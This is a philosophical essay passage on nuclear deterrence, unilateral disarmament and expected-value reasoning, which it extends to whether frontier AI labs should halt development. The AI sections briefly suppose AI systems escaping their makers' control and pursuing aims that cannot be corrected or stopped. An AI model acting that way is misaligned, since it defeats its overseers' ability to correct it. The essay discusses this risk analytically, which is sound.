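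Anscombe was not a pacifist. She thought a state could order its soldiers to kill attackers, and that a careful raid on a munitions factory was not murder even if the commander knew some civilians would die. It became murder if he was unscrupulous about what might happen to them. She also granted that the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, since the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender and would otherwise have invaded Japan. She thought the Allies were wrong to insist on it, but her main argument does not depend on that.

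In 1961 Walter Stein edited *Nuclear Weapons: A Catholic Response*, with essays by Anscombe, Peter Geach and others. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalls that people then attributed such concerns to a small minority of Catholics, since fervent anti-communism kept most Catholics close to Western governments. In her essay, *War and Murder* (1961), Anscombe considers the individual who leaves moral judgement to his government. She allows that he may sometimes do this when judging the causes of a war. But she thinks that someone who joins in destroying a city is as plainly in the wrong as a Nazi massacring a village, and cannot excuse himself by saying he obeyed.

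### Willingness in the chain of command

Anscombe's main example was a bombing that had already happened, whereas a deterrent works only while nobody fires it. Kenny concedes that political leaders need not intend to retaliate, as long as they have not ruled it out, and even a president does not know what he would order in a crisis. But a nation has the power to destroy another only if everyone in the chain of command is ready to give or carry out an order to kill millions of non-combatants. All the servicemen Kenny had spoken to hoped that the order would never come. He considered theirs an honourable profession and found it horrible that a good serviceman now had to be willing to commit mass murder.

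A defender of deterrence may answer that this willingness is a very slight evil compared with the loss of peace. Kenny replied that peacetime attitudes would largely decide what happened in a nuclear war. The British war cabinet had years to change its mind about strategy, but a president facing a missile attack would have at most 30 minutes. So he asked defenders of deterrence what they would do if it failed. If they said they would surrender, he thought they agreed with him morally and could calmly discuss risk and expense. If they said they would fire, he thought they had "murder in [their] heart".

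A machine could remove the need for crews who are willing to fire. Lackey imagines a Retaliation Machine that cuts the chance of a nuclear attack from 90 per cent to 10 per cent and would certainly strike back if the attack came. He thinks many people would find it permissible to build one if it were the only way to get this reduction and would not kill many more people than an attack on an undefended country. But somebody would have to build the machine and switch it on, so Kenny's complaint would apply to the engineers instead of the crews.

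### Disarming even if domination follows

Joseph Bernardin chaired the committee that drafted the American Catholic bishops' 1983 letter. According to a report cited in Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, he began with one ground rule, that the committee would not support unilateral nuclear disarmament under any circumstances. The moral theologian Germain Grisez tried to change the bishops' minds. In *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent* (1982), he attacked the idea that Catholics could tolerate deterrence until everyone disarmed. He argued that a government can tolerate a religion it thinks false, because suppressing it would violate people's liberty, but that nobody can merely tolerate his own wrongdoing, because he chooses it.

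According to Catholic Bridge's *Governmental Killing*, the philosophers John Finnis and Joseph Boyle agreed with Grisez that the final letter had fudged the moral issue, and in 1984 they began work on a book. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez (1987), in *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism*, conclude that the Western nuclear powers must disarm immediately and alone. Their argument, which also draws together much of Anscombe's and Kenny's, has four premises and a conclusion:

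- It is always wrong to choose to kill innocent people, even as a means to a good end.
- It is wrong to be willing to do what it would be wrong to do.
- Nuclear deterrence requires some people to be willing to kill innocent people.
- No good result can justify doing what is always wrong.
- These people must therefore stop, and the state must disarm, whatever its rivals do.

The New York Review of Books reports that the authors expected this to leave the West at best like Finland, independent but deferential to Moscow, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. In *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence*, a lecture from April 1982, Grisez had predicted that the Soviet Union would turn the United States into a puppet state and exploit its industry to the limit. He thought that people could still pursue truth, be faithful in marriage and resist false ideology. He rejected the slogan "Better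 red than dead" because it compares two outcomes that he believed no scale could measure, and he offered "Better anything than mortal sin" instead.

The reviewer thought this forecast too gloomy, since a Soviet Union that could hardly cope with Poland would not be eager to govern the richer West. The Soviet bloc collapsed within a few years of the book's publication, but the West was still armed, so nobody knows what the Soviets would have done if it had disarmed. The argument is meant to hold whichever forecast is right.

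The political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects the fourth premise. He agrees that intentionally killing the innocent is evil, but he would allow it when a totalitarian regime threatens the existence of liberal civilisation, as he thought Nazi Germany did when it attacked Britain. He thinks the crews who bombed German cities did their duty and also killed unjustly. The reviewer considers this a contradiction. It does describe how many people feel about such choices, but an exception for extreme danger could permit the whole policy of deterrence, because its defenders thought the danger was constant.

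Religious belief also makes the fourth premise easier to accept. Anscombe tells her readers to calculate consequences only within the limits of God's commandments, because the future is in God's hands. Grisez thought that Soviet domination was less terrible than eternal punishment. An atheist can accept the same prohibition, but has no assurance that obeying it will turn out well in the end.

### George and the weapons laboratory

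Three claims are mixed together in this literature:

- I must not do wrong myself.
- I must not help others do wrong.
- I must keep my character intact.

An example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams shows the difference between them. In a 1973 essay, he imagined George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and is struggling to find work. George has poor health and small children, and his wife's job is straining the family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that the job will otherwise go to a man with no scruples who will pursue the research more zealously.

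Whether George would be doing wrong depends on the work. If he would be designing a plague to release on cities, and that is always wrong, his rival's enthusiasm doesn't excuse him. If he would be developing antidotes, he may not be doing anything wrong.

The claim about helping others is harder to answer. George might work more slowly than his rival, but a getaway driver who drives more slowly than his replacement would have is still helping with the robbery. It also doesn't matter much that George only wants to feed his family. Anscombe mentions seventeenth-century theologians who thought that a servant could hold the ladder for his criminal master if he only meant to avoid dismissal. She calls this "direction of intention" a perverse doctrine, since it would let people justify anything by making a little speech to themselves about their intentions. If George took the job to obstruct the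 research, he would not share the laboratory's aim, but he would have to deceive his employer and do enough real work to keep his job.

People can also take part to a greater or lesser extent. Grisez told officers who planned or maintained the deterrent to stop, and to resign if they had to. He thought workers who made the weapons might not share the murderous intention, but he called their involvement "questionable" and wanted others to help them find different jobs. He advised against withholding taxes as a protest, because taxes also pay for necessary things and other people would have to make up the difference. Anscombe opposed Truman's honorary degree because she thought someone could share the guilt of a bad action just by praising or defending it.

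Williams was mostly interested in George's character. George's convictions are part of what his life is about, and Williams thought it absurd to expect him to drop them whenever other people's plans changed the calculation of what was best. But Williams did not think integrity should always prevail. In a companion example, a captor will kill twenty captives unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, which would save the other nineteen. Williams thought Jim probably should.

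The claim about character is the weakest of the three as an argument for restraint, because it requires only that George sincerely believes the research is wrong. If his rival just as sincerely believes that the country needs the weapons, the rival would keep his integrity by taking the job. To persuade him, George would have to show that the work really is wrong.

Kenny makes a similar argument about a nation's character. He says that a Western country that waged nuclear war on cities would destroy its claim to have values worth defending, and that its institutions would deserve no more loyalty than those of Hitler's Germany. But the country would lose its character because it had committed murder, so this version of the argument also depends on showing that the act is wrong.

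### Clean hands at other people's expense

Critics say that someone who refuses to take part keeps his own conscience clean while other people suffer the consequences. George's refusal may lead to deaths from the weapons that his rival develops faster. Grisez's own forecast strengthens the objection. He expected that without an American deterrent, the Soviet Union would, if necessary, fight terribly destructive wars to dominate competitors such as China. The Chinese would then suffer for America's clean conscience without having been asked. Lackey makes the objection more generally. He says Kenny assumes, without defending it, that each person should choose not to be a murderer, when the aim could instead be to have as few murders as possible.

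Anscombe's 1961 essay contains the main reply. She argues that if people were as responsible for the foreseen results of refusing to act as for their actions, no prohibition would hold. Suppose an innocent person will die unless I do something wicked. On the view she rejects, refusing would make me his murderer, so I could only weigh one evil against the other. Any blackmailer could then make a crime permissible by threatening a worse one. She holds that I am not a murderer if I did not intend the death as an end or a means, and my only alternative was absolutely forbidden.

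Williams argued that refusing need not be vain or self-indulgent. Some people who refuse are mainly admiring their own purity, but a person can refuse to kill a child because he cares about the child, without thinking about himself.

Anscombe's reply shows that refusing to kill is different from killing, but not that the results of refusing don't matter. In discussing limited nuclear strikes, Kenny argues that if an aggressor answers such a strike by destroying Western cities, the aggressor is mainly responsible, but a government that foresaw the retaliation and went ahead is responsible too. By the same reasoning, a government that disarms and foresees conquest bears some responsibility for it. The government can still answer that the alternative was murder, but if the alternative was only dangerous or regrettable, this answer fails and the government has to weigh the consequences.

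### Is frontier AI development wrong in itself?

The director of PauseAI US, a campaign group, believes that every actor has a moral duty not to advance dangerous AI capabilities, even if rivals continue to do so. In this respect, the position resembles Anscombe's view of murder. The director also expects that a pause by one country would slow the others, but the duty does not depend on that prediction.

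The integrity argument against building frontier AI rests on the premise that advancing it is wrong, which is much harder to establish than the wrongness of burning cities. AI developers' plans do not depend on anyone being in danger. If their systems escaped control and killed people, the deaths would be unintended, and Anscombe does not count every unintended death as murder.

A better starting point is Kenny's claim, quoted by Lackey, that a killer can be guilty of murder without intending a death if he acts with reckless disregard for human life. Kenny applied this to nuclear strikes on military targets. An AI developer who believes its work might kill everyone, and carries on without adequate precautions, is open to the same charge.

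But Lackey found a gap in Kenny's reasoning that matters even more for AI. Kenny also opposed battlefield nuclear weapons because using them could lead to all-out war. Lackey replied that an act is not murder merely because it makes murder more likely. He thought the risk of escalation was a serious moral objection but could not support an absolute ban. Likewise, training a model that might lead to a catastrophe is serious, but it is not the same as causing the catastrophe.

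Whether an act is reckless also depends on the alternatives. An operation that kills one patient in five is reckless if the patient is healthy, but may be right if the patient would otherwise die. The careful firm's defence, that it lowers a risk its rivals have already created, may be false, but it is relevant. Judging whether a developer is reckless therefore requires asking what its rivals would do, a question that Anscombe's argument had made unnecessary.

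The lack of consent supports a stricter duty. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him even if a worse surgeon was about to do the same. If imposing a grave risk without consent is wrong in the same way, a developer should stop whatever its rivals do. But people put up with some imposed risks, such as those from other people's driving, so even this argument depends on how dangerous frontier AI is.

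Two of the three claims depend on frontier development actually being wrong. If it is not, developers are not doing wrong and their staff are not helping them do it. The claim about character still holds, because an engineer who sincerely thinks the work is wrong has a reason to leave even if he is mistaken. That reason does not apply to colleagues who disagree with him, and it does not establish that a government should stop its own labs.

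### Leaving and staying

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a model. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces the posts announcing his resignation, in which he claimed that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives used milder language in the press.

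His complaint that the companies are gambling with people's lives is a charge of recklessness. If it is correct, he had been helping with something wrong, and his role was central because a lab cannot build a frontier model without pretraining. Someone else's willingness to do the job would not have excused him. Giving up his unvested stock options is good evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right about the risk.

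His resignation may also have had effects that George's refusal would not. His posts drew more than 100 million views, Kim reports, and one reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Hubinger agreed that AI could kill all humans and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

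Hubinger shared Coxon's fear but was still working at the company. His reply did not argue for staying, but the usual argument is that if everyone who fears AI leaves, the labs will consist of people who don't. Safety researchers inside a lab can find dangerous behaviour before a release and argue for delay. A firm's character also depends largely on who works there, so by leaving, these researchers could damage the firm's character even as they preserved their own.

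Grisez partly supports this position. He thought upright people should keep contributing to debates about military strategy while the deterrent lasted, to limit the harm. He also noted that Catholic theologians allowed an adviser to urge someone set on wrongdoing to choose the lesser evil. But he distinguished advising from carrying out the policy, and wanted the officers to resign. A safety researcher may be doing either. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour is fairly close to advising. Training it to follow instructions may make it safer, but also makes it easier to sell, which helps pay for the next model.

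We can adapt Kenny's question to the defenders of deterrence by asking what the researcher would do if tests showed that the next model was dangerous and the firm released it anyway. A researcher who would refuse to help and leave disagrees with Coxon mainly about timing, while one who would carry on has the kind of willingness that Kenny objected to in missile crews.

Kenny describes a man who wants to end an affair that threatens his marriage but keeps going to places where he is likely to meet the woman. His friends will doubt that he is sincere. Kenny argued that people are in bad faith when they treat their own future decisions as risks outside their control. An estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is partly a forecast of what AI developers will decide to do. A chief executive who quotes such an estimate like a weather forecast is open to Kenny's criticism. The criticism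 applies less to an individual researcher, who doesn't make most of those decisions but does decide whether to keep working on the next model.

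## Expected-value arguments for and against disarming alone

Someone who rules out no act in advance has to judge unilateral disarmament by its probable consequences. The political theorist Russell Hardin (1986), in *Deterrence and Moral Theory*, thought nuclear weapons pushed moral philosophy in this direction. He argued that concern with outcomes comes before concern with kinds of action because these weapons might cause the worst outcome imaginable.

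Philosophers who made expected-value arguments about disarmament in the 1980s mostly compared two disasters, nuclear war and Soviet domination. They disagreed about how much disarming would change the chance of each, how much worse one was than the other, and how to choose when nobody knew the probabilities.

### The condition for disarming

Let D stand for deterrence and U for unilateral disarmament. Let p be the probability of nuclear war over some fixed period and q the probability of domination, so that pD is the chance of war under deterrence and qU is the chance of domination after disarming. (These are not the p and q in the earlier formula for Kavka's threat.) W and S measure how bad nuclear war and domination would be, respectively, on a scale where avoiding both counts as zero.

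Weighting badness by probability, as before, gives each policy's expected badness:

- deterrence: pD·W + qD·S
- disarmament: pU·W + qU·S

Disarming is better when its total is smaller. With the war terms on one side and the domination terms on the other, the condition is:

(pD − pU)·W > (qU − qD)·S

The left side is the harm that disarming prevents by making war less likely, and the right side is the harm it adds by making domination more likely. If disarming reduces the chance of war, the condition is equivalent to W/S > (qU − qD)/(pD − pU). The fraction on the right is the extra chance of domination that a country accepts for each unit of war risk it removes. Disarming is worth it if war is more than that many times as bad as domination.

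An example with invented numbers shows how this works. It assumes that the two disasters cannot both happen.

| | Deterrence | Disarmament | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 0.10 | 0.02 | down 0.08 |
| Domination | 0.02 | 0.30 | up 0.28 |
| Either disaster | 0.12 | 0.32 | up 0.20 |

If disarming raises the probability of domination by 0.28 and lowers the probability of war by 0.08, it is the better choice when war is more than 3.5 times as bad as domination (0.28 divided by 0.08). If domination counts as 1 and war is ten times as bad, the expected badness is 1.02 under deterrence and 0.50 after disarming. If war is only twice as bad, the figures are 0.22 and 0.34, so deterrence is better.

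Some supporters of deterrence would have rejected the assumption that disarming reduces the risk of war, because they believed that only the threat of retaliation prevented a Soviet nuclear attack. In their view, disarming would make both war and domination more likely. The left side of the condition is then negative, and disarming has the lower expected value however bad war is. So anyone who argues for disarmament on expected-value grounds has to show that it would reduce the risk of war.

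### Lackey's fifteen to one

In the formula, war is equally bad under both policies. Lackey's argument in "Missiles and Morals" (1982) depends on dropping that assumption. He argued as a utilitarian, judging policies by their total effect on everyone's welfare.

Three years later, Lackey summarised his argument as a comparison of the most likely kind of nuclear war under each policy. Under deterrence, that was a war in which both superpowers fired, and if the United States had disarmed, it was a one-sided Soviet attack. He estimated that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties.

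If a two-sided war would kill 15 times as many people as a one-sided attack, deterrence leads to fewer expected deaths only if it makes war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack on a disarmed United States. For example, if a disarmed United States faced a 15 per cent chance of attack, deterrence would have to keep the chance of war below 1 per cent. Lackey did not believe the difference in likelihood was that large, so he concluded that utilitarians should condemn deterrence.

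Because a probability cannot exceed 1, deterrence does worse than even a policy certain to cause a single one-sided attack if the chance of a two-sided war is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent. Defenders of deterrence therefore had to believe that the risk of war was small in absolute terms, or reject Lackey's way of counting.

The ratio of fifteen is questionable because it is an estimate and compares only the most likely war of each type. A full calculation would average over all possible wars, including a small exchange under deterrence and a massive attack on a disarmed country. The resulting ratio could be higher or lower than fifteen.

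The 1985 summary also measures everything in lives, so it counts a bloodless domination as no loss. Lackey acknowledged that many people worried about nuclear blackmail, and said that he had dealt with it in the original article and in his 1984 book. Counting domination as a harm could change the result substantially. Suppose, again with invented figures, that disarming carries a 10 per cent chance of a one-sided attack that kills 10 million people, and deterrence a 5 per cent chance of a two-sided war that kills 150 million. Expected deaths are then 1 million after disarming and 7.5 million under deterrence. If disarming also raised the chance of domination by 28 percentage points, deterrence would still be the better choice for anyone who thought domination worse than about 23 million deaths.

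Kavka's "Doubts About Unilateral Disarmament" and Hardin's "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament" were both published in 1983 as replies to Lackey, and Lackey (1983) answered them in *Disarmament Revisited*. Lackey's two-way comparison leaves out mutual disarmament, the alternative in Hardin's title. If unilateral disarmament would save lives but mutual disarmament would save more, a government has a reason to try for an agreement first. That reason weakens the longer the talks fail, since the risk of war continues in the meantime.

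Kavka objected to using expected-value arguments here at all, because he thought nobody had good enough estimates of the probabilities. He had proposed a different rule for choosing without such estimates.

### Red or dead

Cold War arguments about disarmament were often about whether it was better to be "red or dead". Jeff McMahan thought people's answers depended on which they feared more. Opponents of nuclear weapons tended to fear nuclear war more than they feared the Soviets, and supporters the reverse. But every actual policy carried some chance of both Soviet rule and nuclear war, so none offered a plain choice between them, and most of the people a war would affect were not Western voters.

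McMahan, in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), therefore rebuilt the argument on a broader basis. It has seven numbered steps:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination (a) where future generations are concerned, (b) for people in the United States and allied countries, and (c) for everyone else, including the Soviets.
2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent domination.
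3. Existing deterrence will very probably prevent domination, but it has a significant chance of leading to nuclear war, even within about 30 years.
4. Replacing it with non-nuclear defence would make war less likely and domination more likely, but the rise would not be significantly greater than the fall.
5. Any other bad effects, even added to the greater risk of domination, would not outweigh the reduced risk of war.
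6. A policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the rise is not significantly greater than the fall and that no other bad effects tip the balance.
7. Unilateral American disarmament with non-nuclear defence would therefore be better than the existing policy.

McMahan used "non-nuclear defence" to mean giving up every nuclear weapon while relying on other forces, such as a larger conventional army, a territorial militia or expanded civil defence. He thought the argument applied equally to the Soviet Union, but he directed it at the country his readers could influence.

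McMahan supports the second part of step 1 by pointing out that a nuclear war would probably kill most people in the countries that fought it, while most people living under Soviet rule seemed to find their lives worth living. People who would rather die than submit could still choose death under Soviet rule, but those killed in a war would have no choice. McMahan adds that the survivors would not keep their freedoms either, citing the historian Michael Howard, who expected any American government that emerged from a nuclear war to be authoritarian.

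For neutral countries, he asks whether readers would rather be a dissident in Poland at the time or have been one in Iran under the US-backed Shah. The comparison fairly shows that Western power did not bring freedom everywhere. It is weaker evidence about a world in which the Soviet Union had no rival, because Moscow might have treated its client states worse if they had nowhere else to turn.

### Whether disarming would make war less likely

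McMahan gives five reasons deterrence was dangerous. Accurate missiles gave both sides a reason to fire early. Competition over new technology produced more such weapons. A false alarm could lead to a launch by mistake. Other countries copied the superpowers. China armed partly out of fear of them, India partly out of fear of China, and Pakistan was trying to follow India. Finally, threatening to incinerate people kept both sides afraid and hostile.

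Disarming would reduce most of these dangers. The Soviets would have no American missiles to destroy in a preemptive strike. An accidental Soviet launch could still destroy an American city, but it would not set off an American response. McMahan also thought the Soviets might scrap many of their own weapons, since a significant share of them were aimed at American missile silos and bomber bases.

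A disarmed America couldn't deter a nuclear attack, but McMahan asked why the Soviets would launch one. They would no longer need to defend themselves against American missiles, and he thought it too cynical to suppose they would attack out of malice. The most plausible motive was coercion. They might destroy a city or two, or threaten to, to force a surrender.

McMahan counts one or two nuclear explosions used for blackmail as a harm of domination, not as nuclear war. His premises are about extensive nuclear use with widespread destruction, and most of them would be false if one or two explosions counted as a war. Lackey instead treated a one-sided attack as the war to expect after disarmament. Either definition is legitimate, but the numbers have to match it. On McMahan's definition, pU is very low, while S has to include the cities lost to blackmail as well as the political consequences.

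He concedes that disarming might significantly increase the risk of nuclear blackmail, but argues that several things would still restrain the Soviets. The United States would probably start to rearm, and other frightened countries might build weapons of their own. Even a successful blackmailer would have to govern a large country whose people were united against it. European NATO members together produced substantially more than the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, so with American help they could afford conventional forces strong enough to defeat an invasion.

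These are reasonable points, but they don't establish step 4. McMahan admits that the increase in the risk of domination is "a matter of speculation". He then says that because disarming would greatly reduce the risk of large-scale war, it is hard to believe that the risk of domination would rise by significantly more. This doesn't follow, because the probability of war can fall only as far as zero. If it starts at 10 per cent, it can fall by at most 10 percentage points, while the probability of domination starts low and has much further to rise. McMahan saw this difficulty, which is why he insists in step 3 that the existing risk of war is significant.

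The invented example would fail his test, since disarming raises the risk of domination by 0.28 and lowers the risk of war by only 0.08. Disarming could still have the lower expected badness, because the condition derived earlier allows a large increase in the risk of domination when war is bad enough. McMahan similarly says that the more important it is to prevent war, the greater the risk of domination we should accept in exchange. He thinks future generations matter to this trade-off.

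### How much the future counts

When McMahan wrote the essay in 1983, most scientists seemed to think that a nuclear war would probably not end the human race. He later added a note saying that research on nuclear winter had made extinction seem more likely and strengthened his argument. Even a small chance of extinction can greatly increase W. Suppose the loss of all future generations would be 100 times as bad as a war's harm to people now alive, and a war had a 5 per cent chance of causing that loss. These figures are also invented, but they would make W six times as large. If war had previously seemed only as bad as domination, avoiding it would now be worth a price of 3.5.

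A critic can reply that people who never exist lose nothing, whereas people living under Soviet rule would lose their freedom, so concern for our descendants seems to favour risking war over risking domination. McMahan thinks this is mistaken, for a reason he credits to the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so after a few generations everyone alive would be someone who would not otherwise have been born. If their lives were worth living, they could not complain that domination had made them worse off. Any reason to spare future people Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning it does not depend on making particular people better off. McMahan thinks that, from an impersonal point of view, it matters more that future people exist at all than that they avoid Soviet rule.

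He also argues that we have a moral reason to create people who would have good lives. It would be wrong to create someone whose life would be utterly miserable, and the best explanation is that doing so harms that person. But if coming into existence can harm someone, it can also benefit someone, and we have some reason to give people benefits.

The natural objection is that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody. Creating a miserable child is bad for the child, but not conceiving a happy child is bad for nobody. McMahan answers with a policy that gives existing people small benefits and lowers the quality of life far in the future. If the policy also changes who is born, and those people's lives are still worth living, it seems wrong even though it is bad for nobody.

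Counting possible lives creates its own problem, which philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. If every additional life worth living makes the world better, then a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one in which everyone flourished. McMahan avoids this conclusion by giving more weight to the quality of lives than to their number, and by holding that below a certain quality, no increase in numbers can make up for a further decline in quality.

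In another of McMahan's examples, failing to settle a second planet might deprive as many people of life as extinction would, but extinction seems far worse. He says this is because extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the meaning of living people's projects. This is plausible, and it means that part of the badness of extinction does not grow with the number of people who might have lived. Simply adding up possible lives may therefore give a much larger W than McMahan's reasoning supports.

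His argument also relies on Soviet domination ending some day. A tyranny that lasted as long as humanity would affect every future generation, so S would grow along with W.

### Avoiding any disaster at all

In a 1980 article, Kavka considered a person who can confidently rank the possible outcomes by likelihood and by badness but has no reliable figures for either. Such a person might be sure that war is worse than domination without knowing by how much. Under Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, it is rational for this person to choose the policy with the lowest probability of any disaster. He thought this favoured deterrence, even though deterrence was more likely than disarmament to lead to war, the worse disaster.

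In the invented example, the chance of either disaster is 0.12 under deterrence and 0.32 after disarming, so disaster avoidance favours deterrence. It would still favour deterrence even if war were a thousand times as bad as domination. Disaster avoidance gives the same answer that the expected-value condition would give if W and S were equal.

The three approaches differ in how high a price they accept:

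- On expected value, disarm if the price is lower than W/S.
- On McMahan's step 6, disarm if the price is not much above 1, war is significantly worse than domination, and nothing else tips the balance.
- On Kavka's principle, disarm only if the price is below 1.

Kavka's principle looks strange when the two probabilities are close. It implies that a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war is preferable to an 11 per cent chance of domination, which few people who think war much worse would accept. Kavka could answer that the principle is meant for people who don't have such figures and so can't calculate an expected value, but who may still be able to tell which policy is more likely to avoid disaster altogether.

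McMahan doubts that they can tell. Kavka assumed that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament, or pD < qU. This is not enough to show that deterrence has the lower total risk of disaster, because each policy also carries a risk of the other disaster. Kavka also needs to assume that war after disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence.

Suppose, for illustration, that deterrence carries a 0.10 probability of war and a 0.08 probability of domination, while disarming carries a 0.01 probability of war and a 0.15 probability of domination. The total probability of disaster is 0.18 under deterrence and 0.16 after disarming, so disarming is the better way to avoid disaster. If the probability of domination after disarming were 0.30, the order of the four probabilities would be the same, but the total for disarming would be 0.31 and deterrence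 would be better. A person who knows only the order can't decide between the policies.

McMahan thought war would be very unlikely after disarmament. To show that the risk of domination under deterrence was not negligible, he cites supporters of deterrence, who often warned that some weakness in the American arsenal would let the Soviets force a surrender. This argument works against people who gave such warnings but not against anyone who thought them exaggerated, and McMahan himself says that deterrence was very likely to prevent domination. His reply shows that Kavka's principle may not settle the question, but it does not show that the principle supports disarmament.

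Each man also limited his own rule. Kavka conceded that if war under deterrence was likely, avoiding all disaster was "a rather forlorn hope" and it became more important to avoid the worse one. McMahan allowed that it might be rational to keep deterrence if disarming made domination almost certain, even where the conditions in step 6 held. This concedes less than it seems to, because if domination would be almost certain after disarming, and its probability rose no more than the probability of war fell, then some disaster was already almost certain under deterrence. Deterrence could offer much hope of avoiding both disasters only if the word "significantly" is read loosely.

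Another possible rule, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin would favour disarmament if disarming made nuclear war impossible, no matter how likely domination became, but if war remained barely possible, both policies would have the same worst outcome and maximin would give no reason to choose between them. The rule is hard to use for a question like this because its result changes when a probability moves from zero to one in a million. Kavka saw difficulties with both maximin and expected utility.

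Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for giving it extra weight. The first is ambiguity aversion, meaning that when we can't assign precise probabilities, we should decide as if the unfavourable ones were true. The second is risk avoidance, which gives worse outcomes more weight even when we know their probabilities. Ambiguity aversion alone does not decide between deterrence and disarmament, because it requires assuming both that war is likely under deterrence and that domination is likely under disarmament.

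Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, argue that people who follow standard methods of maximising expected utility may fail to prevent catastrophes that they could have avoided fairly cheaply. But precautionary rules are difficult to state consistently. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a mathematical argument by the philosopher Martin Peterson that the precautionary principle is incoherent when stated precisely. Stewart argues that treating some outcomes as incomparable does not necessarily avoid this problem.

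### What McMahan did not conclude

McMahan's case for unilateral disarmament argues only that disarming would be better than the deterrence of his day. He leaves open whether some other policy would be better than both. One candidate was minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the smallest arsenal that would deter a nuclear attack. He thought this policy had much to recommend it, at least for a time.

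In his 1987 book, Kavka compared disarmament with minimum deterrence from the start, because he thought minimum deterrence far superior to what the superpowers were doing. The two philosophers could therefore both be right, because disarming might be better than the existing policy but worse than keeping a small arsenal. If a small arsenal cut the chance of war in the invented example from 0.10 to 0.04 and left the chance of domination at 0.02, going on to disarm completely would add 14 percentage points to the chance of domination for each point it took off the chance of war, compared with 3.5 when disarming from the existing policy.

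### Estimating the chance of nuclear war

None of these writers could measure p. In *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, Rendall (2007) says that 1 per cent a year "does not seem outlandish" for the Cold War but that we can only guess. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz believed the chance of major war between nuclear states approached zero, and mocked earlier predictions that the weapons would soon go off. Rendall replies that a few decades of peace are too short to tell whether the risk over that period was 40 per cent or 15 per cent.

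He is right about this. If the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding war for 40 years is about two in three, so the peace of the Cold War is roughly what we should expect even if the risk was serious. The same rate gives a 26 per cent chance of war over McMahan's 30 years and more than 50 per cent over 69. After seven years, the cumulative chance exceeds one in fifteen, the level at which, on Lackey's figures, deterrence does worse than a one-sided attack that is certain to happen.

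The length of time considered also matters because a country that disarms takes on the risk of domination straight away, while the reduction in war risk builds up year after year. Rendall thinks disarming might make living people less safe but benefit those born 300 years later. A country's present and future citizens may therefore have opposing interests, although the debate is usually about what is good for the country.

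Rendall nevertheless doubts that Russia and the United States should disarm completely. Neither could reliably bind itself not to rearm during a conflict, and he thinks a failed attempt at disarmament could make catastrophic war more likely. This complicates McMahan's argument that the prospect of American rearmament would discourage Soviet blackmail, because the same prospect would give the Soviets a reason to strike before the new weapons were ready. McMahan replies that they would have to destroy America's many nuclear reactors, spreading fallout around the world. That might deter them, but the incentive to strike still makes pU higher than it first appears.

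Small changes in such estimates can reverse the result. In the invented example, disarming adds 3.5 percentage points of domination risk for each point of war risk it removes. If the chance of war under deterrence were 0.05 instead of 0.10, that ratio would rise to more than 9. If only the chance of domination after disarming changed, from 0.30 to 0.10, the ratio would fall to 1. Well-informed people disagreed about these chances by at least this much.

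### What carries over to AI

The choice between two disasters has a close counterpart in AI. A developer or state that holds back may make loss of control, in which AI systems pursue aims their makers cannot correct or stop, less likely, but may also make it more likely that a less cautious rival comes to dominate. The probabilities are different when a rival that carries on could cause loss of control for everybody, but the choice still involves accepting more of one danger to reduce another.

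The dispute over decision rules also applies to AI. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about restraint, because one wants the lowest chance of any disaster and the other mainly wants to avoid the worst one. They may also find it harder than in the nuclear case to agree on which disaster is worst. McMahan could judge nuclear war worse than Soviet domination partly because he expected the Soviet Union to fall eventually. That reason would no longer hold if advanced AI could make a regime permanent.

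Reliable probabilities are even scarcer for AI. Estimates of nuclear risk could at least draw on crises, false alarms and one small nuclear war, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent for the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is a judgement by someone close to the work, and others close to it give very different figures. Even if he is right, his figure is an estimate of pD alone. To decide whether to hold back, a developer also needs to know how much its own restraint would lower that probability and raise the probability of domination.

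## Nuclear winter and weapons that endanger their owner

McMahan strengthened his argument because of research on nuclear winter, the cold that smoke from burning cities might cause. Strategists had mostly assumed that nuclear weapons endangered their owner only because an enemy might fire back or fire first. If the warnings about nuclear winter are right, a large enough attack would ruin the attacker even if nobody retaliated.

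### From burning cities to failed harvests

The heat of a nuclear explosion can start fires kilometres away, and the blast starts more, for instance by breaking gas lines. If much of a dense city is burning at once and the wind is weak, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which burns as a single column and draws in air from all sides. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima in 1945 but not at Nagasaki, probably because of the uneven ground there. Such fires produce soot because they burn without enough oxygen.

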